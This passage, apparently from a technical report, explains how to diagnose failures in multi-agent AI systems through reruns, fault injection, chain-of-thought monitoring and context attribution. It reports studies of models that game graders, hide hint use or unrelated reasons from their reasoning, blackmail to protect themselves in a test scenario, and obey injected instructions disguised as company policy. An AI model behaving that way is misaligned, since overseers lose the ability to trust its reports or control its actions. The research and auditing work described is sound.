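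The unchanged reruns must also start from the same point as the corrected ones. Shah points out that when agents continue from an early step, they make every later decision again. If the engineer let the coordinator repeat step 1, the summarising agent would also write a new summary, and some runs would be harmless even though nothing was wrong with step 1. An engineer who compared those runs with the single original failure would wrongly conclude that step 1 mattered.

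She also has to decide what "unchanged" means. In the test above, the summarising agent wrote a new summary each time, so the result shows how much harm a correct summary prevents compared with the summaries this agent usually writes. If she kept the original sentence and reran only the later agents, the test would measure the effect of that sentence. Harm would then probably follow almost every time, because the checking agent would never see the flags.

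### What a valid rerun has to restore

Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide what must be restored before a rerun into the environment (such as files and databases), the internal state of the running programs, and the history that the agent can see. The internal state is easy to overlook. In one experiment, they saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each with a fixed script in place of a language model. Nine of the 24 restored runs differed from the live run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, all 24 runs matched.

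Copies restored from the same saved state matched each other in all 24 cases, so a check that compared only copies would have missed the fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want investigators to compare an unedited rerun with the live run and publish how often the two match. They found no such figure for any of the existing rerun methods they examined. In their own experiment, differences between the rerun and the live run never changed the final score, but they did not measure how such differences affect a language model.

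An exact repeat may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers. Shah notes that answers vary even with the temperature set to zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, because the servers process requests in batches of different sizes and this affects how numbers are rounded. An investigator can get an exact repeat by running a model on their own machine with a fixed random seed and one request at a time. Otherwise they have to rely on how often a result occurs across repeated runs, as in the accounts example.

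The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model before the test. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, observe that an investigator can keep an open-weight model fixed, because anyone can download its files, but can't do the same with other models. Suppose the engineer can get only a newer version of the summarising model, and it never drops the flags. Her unchanged reruns will then all be harmless, and she can learn nothing from them about the original failure.

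Outside systems are harder to restore. A company can restore its own database from a backup, but it can't reset another company's website or a person who has already answered an email. One solution is to give the agents the responses recorded during the original run. *AgentCheck* (2026) presents a program that sits between an agent and its tools, records the calls and can alter the responses. A program in that position could also replay recorded responses. This works until an agent in the changed run makes a request that no agent made in the original. From then on, somebody has to simulate the responses, and the test result depends partly on the simulation.

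Some actions, such as deleting accounts under legal hold, are too harmful to repeat. Shah's demonstrations use mocked tools and exclude real tools with side effects. The engineer in the example can run the deletion tool on a copy of the database, or stop each rerun when the execution agent requests the deletion and count the requests. If she stops the reruns there, she won't see whether an agent would have noticed the mistake afterwards and restored the accounts.

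An investigator who restarts the agents after the damage has to undo the damage as well as correct the history. For example, if the engineer restarts the system after the deletion and corrects only the old summary, the agents will read about nine protected accounts that no longer exist, a situation that no real run would have produced.

### Correcting and breaking steps to label failures

Researchers can use reruns to produce many failures with a known decisive step, then train or test other methods on them. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran six multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and AutoGen, on six collections of programming, mathematics and general assistance tasks. They then used one procedure for runs that failed and another for runs that succeeded.

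Failed runs were analysed by counterfactual replay. An analysing model, DeepSeek-R1, received the whole run, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting at the first step, it wrote a small correction, and the system regenerated every later step. If the task now succeeded, the procedure labelled the corrected step as decisive and stopped; otherwise it moved to the next step.

The procedure for successful runs was fault injection. It chose a step at random, had a model corrupt the action at that step, and let the system continue. If the run then failed, the corrupted step was labeled as the cause.

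Together, the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled failures. Zhang and colleagues used them to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B, which identifies the responsible agent and step from a log without rerunning anything. When given the correct answer to the task, it identified the right step in 12 of the 58 failures in Who&When that came from a hand-built system. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the general models at identifying steps, got 10 right. On the other 126 failures, which came from automatically generated systems, AgenTracer-8B scored 42.9% and Claude 40.7%. Without the correct answer, Claude was slightly ahead on those 126. Matching Claude is an achievement for a far smaller model, but AgenTracer-8B's lead is small. When Zhang and colleagues gave its diagnoses to several systems for further attempts at their tasks, performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2%.

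The labels are less certain than they look, because the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe reruns the task only once per correction and never reruns it unchanged for comparison. Suppose that reruns of the accounts task end well 30% of the time regardless of what the engineer changes in steps 1 and 2. The procedure tries those steps first, and the chance that at least one of the two reruns ends well by luck is 51%. If one does, the procedure would label the wrong step without testing step 3. Fault injection has a similar problem, because a run that succeeded by luck may fail the second time whichever step the model corrupts.

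A correction can also reveal the answer. Zhang and colleagues instructed the analysing model not to reveal the complete solution, but it had access to the solution when it wrote each correction. In the accounts example, an analyser with access to the list of nine holds might "correct" the coordinator's message at step 1 to "delete only the 403 accounts that are not on hold". That would prevent the harm, even though the coordinator had done nothing wrong. Since the procedure stops at the earliest correction that works, such hints would shift the labels towards the start of the run.

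Operators can use fault injection before anything goes wrong. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) offers it as a setting that developers can add to an existing system, at the points where agents exchange messages or call tools and models. The company in the example could have deliberately removed the flags from one handoff, using a copy of the database, and learned that its checking agent could not notice they were missing.

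### Testing a single diagnosis

An investigator who already suspects a step needs to test only that one. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system for testing suspected steps. They had first reviewed 29 of the human-labelled failures in Who&When and found the label doubtful in 14. In 9 of those 14, the agents had tried several plans during one run, and each attempt could contain its own decisive mistake.

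DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", first has a model split the run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, the model identifies a step that may have caused the failure and proposes a specific edit to test this, changing either the coordinator's plan or an instruction the coordinator gave another agent. DoVer then loads a saved checkpoint, inserts the edit and lets the system continue. It does this three times for each edit.

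A diagnosis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer do, another model judges whether the agents carried out the edit and how much further they got. The diagnosis is partly confirmed if, in at least two reruns, the agents carried out the edit and made clear progress. It is refuted if they carried out the edit in at least two reruns without such progress. Any other result is inconclusive.

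Ma and colleagues tested DoVer on Magentic-One with questions from AssistantBench and GAIA, two collections of tasks that need web searches and other tools, and on a second system with mathematics problems from GSMPlus:

| Tasks | Attempts edited | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
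| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

One of the model's refuted diagnoses, for a question about a train timetable, was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The edit was therefore an instruction to open the file, but the agent had already opened it, and the reruns failed as before. Refuting this diagnosis was useful because it sounded plausible and an engineer might have spent a day on it. But a refutation covers only the edit that DoVer tried, and a better edit at the same step might still have worked.

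Inconclusive results often occurred because an agent could not follow the edited instruction. In one case, the instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits repaired three cases that had been inconclusive. DoVer changes only the coordinator's text, so it can't add a missing ability, but its results can help an engineer find what is missing.

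The main weakness is that Ma and colleagues report no reruns without an edit alongside these figures, so some of the repairs may be luck. How many depends on how often the system succeeds when rerun unchanged. If it succeeds 30% of the time, an edit that does nothing will still produce at least two successes in three reruns in about 22% of tests. If it succeeds 7% of the time, that will happen in 1% to 2% of tests. Canale and Soulis cite a measurement from *Repair or Resample?* (2026) in which unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of failures, but those were different failures, so the rate for DoVer's tasks may differ.

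Canale and Soulis included this comparison in their method. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where software can restore any earlier state by repeating the recorded actions and checking that every result is identical. A diagnosing model chooses one step of a failed run and one replacement action, and the original agent continues from there five times. The diagnosing model's score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the agent's own action at the same step. This is the formula from the accounts example, with successes in place of harm.

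The researchers selected 62 recurring failures that rarely corrected themselves when the agent restarted from its first irreversible action. Even so, when they repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, those successes would have looked like repairs. After the researchers subtracted them, the best of 13 diagnosing models improved the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63.

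In one of the 62 runs, the agent handled a complaint about late deliveries but failed the final check because a required email was missing or incomplete. When a diagnosing model replaced the email, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five after the original email. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent never succeeded, compared with three times in five with the original refund. The comparison shows that this second change made success less likely, rather than just failing to help.

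Canale and Soulis also tried to stop corrections from giving the agent the answer. The diagnosing model has to choose an ordinary action rather than send the agent advice, and the software discards any written reason and shortens other text. This blocks the most obvious way to pass on the answer, but a model that issues the correct refund has still done part of the agent's work. They also accept that a correction can work at a step other than the one where the failure began. If an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step may succeed, so a successful correction doesn't settle which step to call the cause.

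### Comparing reruns without writing a correction

An investigator can rerun an agent without correcting anything, which avoids the risk of giving it the answer. Shen and colleagues took 107 failed runs by two open-weight agents on programming tasks, restarted the agent from successive points in each run, and estimated the chance of success from each point. A sharp fall in that chance between two points suggests that something between them did the damage. Once the chance reaches roughly zero, the run has passed the point of no return. In the accounts example, the chance of a harmless ending would be 30% just before step 3 and close to zero just after the original summary.

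*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents FAMAS, a method that also works without restoring earlier states. It reruns the whole task 20 times from the beginning and looks for actions that occur more often in the failed runs. It adapts a debugging technique in which programmers run many tests, record which parts of the program each test uses, and suspect the parts that failing tests use most.

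Two runs of a multi-agent system rarely contain the same words, so a language model first converts each log into a list of entries that give the agent, its action and the resulting state. It then groups entries with the same meaning. For each entry in the original failed run, FAMAS calculates a score based on this formula:

```
score = ½ × ( F/(F + M)  +  F/(F + S) )

F = failed runs that contain the entry
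M = failed runs that lack it
S = successful runs that contain it
```

The first fraction is high if most failures contain the entry, and the second is high if most runs with the entry fail. FAMAS gives less weight to repeated occurrences when it counts F and S. It then raises the score if the entry makes up a large part of what that agent does, or if the original run repeated it. FAMAS picks the entry with the highest score as the cause of the failure.

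Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on all of Who&When. It identified the right agent in 57.6% of cases and the right action in 29.3%, compared with at best 54.6% and 19.7% for models that only read the log. Most of the gain came from the hand-built system, where FAMAS found the right action in 41.4% of cases. On the automatically generated systems, it found the right action in 23.8% of cases, slightly below the best log-reading method, which had been given the correct answers to the tasks.

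The reruns may have used a different model from the original runs. Ge and colleagues name Qwen2.5-72B as the model for the replay stage, but the original failures came from GPT-4o, according to Ma and colleagues. If Qwen ran the agents, FAMAS was partly measuring how a different model fails at the same tasks. It still did well, perhaps because many models make the same mistakes on some tasks.

A more basic problem is that FAMAS measures association. Suppose the accounts task runs 21 times, counting the original, and 15 of the runs do harm. The summary without the flags appears in 14 of the harmful runs and one of the harmless ones, so it scores 0.93. The deletion of all 412 accounts appears in every harmful run and no harmless one, so it scores 1. FAMAS's other adjustments are the same for both, because each entry occurs once in 15 of the 21 runs. If the model that reads the logs distinguishes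 deleting 412 accounts from deleting 403, FAMAS will identify the deletion as the cause, but the deletion is the harm the engineer wanted to explain. FAMAS also needs some reruns to succeed, because otherwise it has nothing to compare the failures with.

### What the reruns cost

Testing step 3 in the accounts example takes only 100 steps, because each of the 20 unchanged reruns takes three steps and each of the 20 corrected ones takes two. Searching for an unknown cause in a longer run takes far more. If an engineer tested every step of a 29-step run in the same way, and each rerun continued to step 29, the agents would take about 17,400 steps, or 600 times as many as in the failed run. FAMAS took 105 minutes on average to analyse one failure, and up to 248 for the most complex. Canale and Soulis used small models as their agents, partly because the most capable ones would have needed between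 ten and a hundred times as much computation for each test.

Investigators can save most of this by reading the record first and testing only the steps they suspect, as DoVer does. They can also shorten each rerun. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps all earlier steps fixed, edits what the model sees at one decision, and compares samples from the original and edited versions. In the accounts example, the engineer could add the flags to the checking agent's input and ask it 20 times whether it approves, without running the execution agent. She would learn whether the flags change the checker's decision, but would have to assume that a refusal stops the deletion.

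Cutting reruns short can also hide an effect. In Chen and colleagues' study, the reruns improved the results only slightly, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that they covered just three steps after each change. That may be too few to reveal the effect of a poor early plan.

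## Reading the agents' own reasoning

Rerunning the accounts task showed that the summary at step 3 led to the deletions, but not why the summarising agent left out the nine flags. Many current language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. This is the only part of the record where an agent might state its reason.

Suppose the summarising agent runs on such a model. It could have written "412 idle accounts, safe to delete" after any of these lines of reasoning, which are invented like the rest of the case:

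- "They want one short line. The holds are a detail, and the checker has the request anyway."
- "legal_hold = true probably means that the legal team has cleared the account."
- "The user wants these accounts gone, and mentioning the holds will only cause delay."

The handoff and the tool calls would be identical in all three cases, but each would need a different fix. If the agent left out the holds for brevity, the engineer should rewrite its instruction. If it misread the flag, she should rename the column. If it hid the holds to avoid a delay, she should stop using the agent until she knows what else it has hidden.

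### Why a model may have to write its reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, makes the case for reading a model's written reasoning. It argues that on hard tasks a model cannot do without this text. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

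Korbak and colleagues think that models are unlikely by default to use words in a private sense that no reader would understand, because models learn from human writing and tend to use language as people do. They add that models often reason in writing even when they don't need to, though this tendency gives weaker assurance than a need would.

Korbak and colleagues also point out that a developer who rewards only the final result gives the model no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good, so the model may write things there that it has learned to keep out of its replies. They cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A log of tool calls would show the transfer but not the reason for it. According to OpenAI, the models in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were likewise "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying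 to deceive automated graders.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests the working-memory argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. A model that now answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues, some stating the answer outright and others taking work to decipher. It also measured whether each model could decipher each clue without writing out any reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues that the model could not decipher that way, METR found only three in which the model might have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the steps of working it out.

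Another model, OpenAI's o3, then read the reasoning and the answers without seeing the clues. It identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did about as well on the easiest clues, which the models often used without mentioning them. Presumably o3 could detect when the reasoning contained too little work for such a hard answer. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and it concedes that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

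Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could easily lose this source of evidence. If developers reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, it may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. Heavy training on results alone may cause the text to drift from readable English, and new architectures may let models do long calculations without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from each model's reasoning, which they call monitorability, and to publish the results. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers two inexpensive measures that any capable language model can score. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer.

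OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which send information through the same layers several times so the model can compute for longer between tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

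### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to make models interpretable. The main evidence against this practice comes from experiments in which researchers know what influenced an answer because they planted the influence.

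Anthropic ran the best-known of these in 2025. Its researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a different option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. They used six kinds of hint:

- an opinion from the user or an expert, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)"
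- an earlier reply, attributed to the model itself, that gave the answer
- a black square next to the right option in a series of example questions
- data attached to the question that included the answer
- computer code, apparently leaked from the grader, that accepted only one answer
- a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so long, careful-looking reasoning isn't necessarily complete. In another part of the experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for exploiting hints. The models exploited them more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

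Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. The models least often acknowledged the hint that looked like their own earlier reply, at a rate of 35.5%. Agents often have earlier conclusions in their context, and the checking agent in the accounts example may similarly have relied on the words "safe to delete" without mentioning them.

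*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. It finds that every model still follows the hints to some extent, although Anthropic had stopped relying on such tests because its newer models seemed to ignore them. All thirty acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes answer without help. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often but rarely said so. But for these and other recent commercial models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentioned.

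The percentages also depend on which model or method is used to judge the reasoning. The Redwood researchers could not reproduce the 39% figure for DeepSeek-R1 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, because R1 seemed far more faithful. When they gave the same texts to Claude 3 Opus, a much older model, the result was close to the original. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

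In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for false ones. A model's calculation is spread over a large network, so any account of it in a few paragraphs must leave things out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a partial account, but an investigator may need the part that is missing. If an agent sent out a file because of something it read on a web page, a sound argument for sending the file that never mentions the page will mislead her.

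The results from METR and Anthropic are compatible, because METR found near-complete reasoning when the model had to write to use the clue, whereas Anthropic's hints took no effort to understand. An agent that plans a break-in over hundreds of steps will probably have to write down much of the plan. Leaving nine flags out of a one-line summary requires no calculation, so the summarising agent could do it without mentioning the holds in its reasoning. The best argument for trusting the chain of thought therefore applies least to the small semantic errors that ordinary logs also don't show.

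### Reasons made up afterwards

A model may also make a decision for one reason and then justify it with another. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) shows this without planted hints. It tested models on pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of two places, so the answers should have been opposite. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and supported each with a different argument. Neither argument mentioned the order of the places, which seems to have influenced the answer.

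One of the Redwood transcripts shows how far a model's reply can diverge from its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had to choose what a hospital should do about a mentally competent 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin. Leaked grading code accepted only a wrong answer, seeking a court order for a guardian. In its reasoning, R1 repeatedly concluded that the hospital should respect her refusal, but it also noted which answer the code accepted and at one point wrote that it would go along with it. Its reply chose the court order and defended it as a safeguard for an isolated patient, without mentioning the code.

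The reply gave a plausible ethical argument that had little to do with the choice. The code appeared only in the reasoning, and even there the last line favoured respecting the refusal. Of the two judging models, Claude Opus 4.8 called the reasoning faithful and Claude 3 Opus did not. Young found a similar gap on a larger scale. A keyword search showed that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers.

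Asking an agent to explain itself afterward is riskier still, because it may no longer have its earlier reasoning. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, models released before GPT-5.6 by default receive the earlier messages of a conversation but not their own reasoning from earlier turns. If the engineer asked such an agent the next day why it had dropped the flags, it would have to infer a reason from the messages, just as she would.

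### Testing whether a sentence mattered

A model can also write a reason before it acts and then act as it would have without that reason. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) calls such reasoning decorative. It cites an experiment in which researchers corrupted individual steps of a chain of thought and found that the changes stopped affecting the answer between 70% and 85% of the way through. Nobody can identify decorative reasoning just by reading it, because it may be relevant, sensible and placed just before the action.

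An investigator can apply the counterfactual test to a single sentence of an agent's reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deletes the sentence and everything after it, then has the model continue from that point many times. Some continuations start with a sentence that means much the same as the deleted one, and others start differently. The investigator then compares how the two groups end.

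Suppose the summarising agent in the accounts example wrote "The holds are a detail", and the engineer samples 100 continuations from just before that sentence. In 50 of them, the model expresses the same thought, and 47 of the resulting summaries omit the flags. In the other 50, it writes something else, and 23 of the summaries omit the flags. The sentence therefore raises the omission rate from 46% to 94%. All 100 continuations start from identical text, so only chance determines which sentence comes next, and the comparison works like a randomised experiment. The agent still omits the flags in almost half of the runs without this thought, so the sentence is only part of the explanation.

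Where an action can have more than two outcomes, Macar and colleagues measure importance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another:

```
importance = sum over outcomes a of  q(a) × log( q(a) / p(a) )

p(a) = share of runs with outcome a when the sentence is present
q(a) = share of runs with outcome a when a sentence with
       a different meaning takes its place
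```

The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference. In the accounts example, it is about 0.86 with natural logarithms.

When researchers delete a sentence, the model often replaces it with another that means the same. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, warns that counting these replacements as changes can overstate the deleted sentence's importance. A deleted thought may also return a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues delete it again each time it reappears. They use the term "resilience" for the number of deletions needed to remove a thought. Their stricter measure includes only the continuations from which the thought has disappeared entirely.

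They applied the method to a test scenario in which a model can blackmail a man named Kyle over an affair, apparently to protect itself. They collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence. Some of the reasoning, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", would look like the motive to most readers. These statements disappeared after one to four deletions, and removing them changed the outcome by only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if two outcomes were equally likely. Sentences about planning the threatening email had a larger effect.

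The finding shows that the models did not need to state a motive of self-preservation to act as they did. The motive could still have influenced them without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues observed something similar with hints. They took reasoning that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned the hint, and gave its opening sentences to the same model without the hint. For each of 40 questions, they added one sentence at a time and sampled 100 answers at each point. The model became steadily more likely to choose the hinted answer as it received more of the text, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to stop and reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

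Typing a new sentence into the reasoning is an unreliable test, though it may seem simpler. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern, and sentences from other runs, and mostly found effects near zero. When they instead chose sentences with the same meaning from the model's own continuations, the effects were much larger, and some removed the blackmail entirely. The models often ignored or overrode text that didn't fit the rest of their reasoning. An engineer who inserted "Remember the legal holds" and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the holds had no influence on the agent's decisions.

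Like other reruns, the method takes a lot of compute. A chain of thought with 50 sentences would take 5,000 continuations at Macar and colleagues' rate, so an investigator would normally test only a few sentences. She also needs the original reasoning and a model that she can restart in the middle of it.

### Several agents, and reasoning that the deployer never receives

When one agent hands work to another, it normally passes on its output but not its reasoning. The checking agent in the accounts example therefore could not have objected to the sender's thought that the holds were a detail. Passing on the whole history doesn't always solve this. OpenAI's interface, for example, lets models in the same family reuse earlier reasoning, but leaves it out when a developer switches to another family.

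As a result, the explanation for a harmful action may not appear in any one agent's reasoning. The checking agent might have written "All 412 accounts are idle and the summary calls them safe, so I approve", which would accurately describe a decision based on incomplete information. The execution agent would have written that it had approval. No agent would have written that it meant to delete accounts under legal hold. An investigator has to read each agent's reasoning alongside what it received and passed on, and look for a fact that one agent had and the next did not.

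The company that runs the agents often cannot read their reasoning because it never receives the raw text. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns it. Developers can request a summary written by a different model. On recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the reasoning field is empty unless they do. The response also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which developers send back with later messages. Anthropic's servers then decrypt it so that the model can continue from it. Some models may also refuse to write out their reasoning in the reply.

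OpenAI does not return the reasoning text either. Its open-weight models, called gpt-oss, are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how companies that run these models themselves can pass on the full text.

| How the company runs its agents | Full reasoning available? | What its log can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models through Anthropic's interface | No | An empty field and an encrypted copy, or a summary if the developer asks for one |
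| OpenAI's hosted models | No | Items that the company cannot read and a count of reasoning tokens |
| gpt-oss and similar open-weight models | Yes | The full text, if the company saves it |

The Redwood researchers could obtain summaries from the hosted GPT models and Google's Gemini models. A developer who wants summaries has to request and save them before anything goes wrong, as with message content in OpenTelemetry. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the company has no original to compare them with. In the trials by Sun and colleagues, repeated compression made clear obstacles sound like formalities, and a single summary could soften a revealing sentence in the same way.

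A company that needs to explain its agents' actions therefore has a reason to use open-weight models where they are good enough for the task. It could then read the full reasoning, save it with the rest of the record and test individual sentences. With a hosted model, the company can ask the provider to examine the reasoning, but the provider may no longer have it or may not agree to help.

### Measurements inside the model

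While a model reads and writes, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. Everything that influences an answer passes through them, whether or not the model writes about it. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that estimates from the activations whether the model is representing a certain fact. They can also run a counterfactual test inside the model by copying activations from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes.

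In the accounts example, a probe might show whether the summarising agent was still representing the nine holds when it wrote "safe to delete". If it wasn't, the agent had probably lost track of them, and any reason it gave for leaving them out would deserve less trust. If the agent was still representing them, the engineer wouldn't yet know whether they had affected the summary, because a model represents many facts that it doesn't use. To find out, she would have to alter the activations that represent the holds and see whether the summary changed.

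Young cites earlier work that looked in a model's activations for signs that an answer is right or wrong when the reasoning contained none. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 finding that models can decide on an answer before they write any reasoning, which would make some of that reasoning a justification after the fact. Both results concern answers to questions, and an acting agent's motive is harder to measure. To train a probe for "wants to avoid a delay", researchers would need many examples of agents that certainly had this motive and many of agents that did not, but the motive is what the investigators are trying to establish.

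Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that such methods would need further breakthroughs before anyone could rely on them to oversee agents. In the meantime, they suggested a more modest use: checking whether the words that seem important to a reader of the reasoning also stand out in the activations.

These measurements require the model's weights, so only the provider can make them for a hosted model. A company that runs an open-weight model doesn't need to have saved the activations, because it can recompute them almost exactly by running the recorded text through the same version of the model. That text has to include the full chain of thought, which was part of the model's input when it wrote the summary.

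## Tracing an action to the instructions and data behind it

Many security researchers care less about what the summarising agent was thinking than about what it had read and whose orders it acted on. An auditor who finds an improper payment at a bank looks for the order behind it and checks whether the person who signed it had the right to do so, without needing to know what the clerk was thinking. On this view, an auditor of AI agents should establish which instruction, document or message led to an action, and on whose authority the agent acted.

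One practical reason to trace an action to the instructions and data behind it is that most commercial systems don't provide the model's internal reasoning. A guide to incident response in SC Media, a publication for security professionals, warns against relying on that reasoning and advises companies to record the material an agent had at each step, what it chose to do and the result.

An agent's reasoning may also mislead if an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) gives an example disguised as company policy, which claims that an audit procedure requires someone to send all messages from the company's Slack channels to an outside address whenever a new colleague joins. An agent that took this for real policy might write, accurately enough, that it was following the rules. An auditor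 who traced the action to its source would find that nobody with authority over the company's messages had written the rule.

Tracing can also explain actions that don't look wrong. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks about a late delivery and immediately receives a refund. The customer is happy and no error occurs, but the agent gave the refund because of a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. The company can correct that memory without knowing the model's internal reasoning.

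### Removing one part of the context at a time

To measure how much one part of the context contributed to an action, an investigator can remove that part, leave the rest unchanged, and see how much less likely the action becomes:

```
influence of a part  =  P(action, given the whole context)
                        − P(action, given the context without that part)
```

This is a counterfactual test of a single decision, so only one agent has to choose again.

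In the accounts example, the engineer applies it to the execution agent at step 5. The agent's context contains the coordinator's instruction (which repeats the administrator's request), the summary, the checking agent's approval and the list of 412 account numbers. She leaves the list in place throughout and measures the probability that the agent requests the deletion of all 412. The figures are invented:

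| Context | Probability of the deletion | Influence of the missing part |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.95 | – |
| Without the coordinator's instruction | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Without the summary | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Without the checker's approval | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The summary had the most influence. The three influences add up to 1.15, which is more than the probability of the deletion, because the summary and the approval partly depend on each other for their effect. The engineer therefore can't treat the figures as shares of responsibility.

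The 0.75 covers only the summary's direct effect on the execution agent. The checking agent gave its approval after reading the same summary, and that approval stays in the context when the engineer removes the summary. Removal also leaves a gap, and the execution agent may hesitate just because something seems to be missing. A better way to test the words "safe to delete" would be to replace the summary with "412 idle accounts".

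The coordinator's instruction has the lowest influence score, though it is the only text in the context that carries the administrator's authority. Without it, the agent would probably still have deleted 412 accounts based on what a summariser and a checker wrote, and neither of them had the authority to order a deletion. A text's influence on an action doesn't show whether the text carried authority, so an auditor needs separate evidence for each.

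### Missing causes and duplicate causes

The nine legal-hold flags don't appear in the table because the summarising agent dropped them at step 3, so they weren't there for the engineer to remove at step 5. The test does direct her to the summary, so she can repeat it on the summarising agent, whose context still contained the flags.

The action to explain is now a summary that omits the holds. In the earlier reruns, the probability of such a summary was about 0.70. If the engineer removes the flags from the search result, the agent has no holds to report and the probability rises to 1. The influence of the flags is therefore 0.70 − 1, or −0.30, which means they made the harmful summary less likely. If she looked only at the highest scores, she would overlook the flags. She might instead find the instruction to write one short line, which would score 0.45 if removing it lowered the probability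 to 0.25. To show that the missing flags mattered later in the run, she would first have to suspect that they were missing, then add them to a later agent's context.

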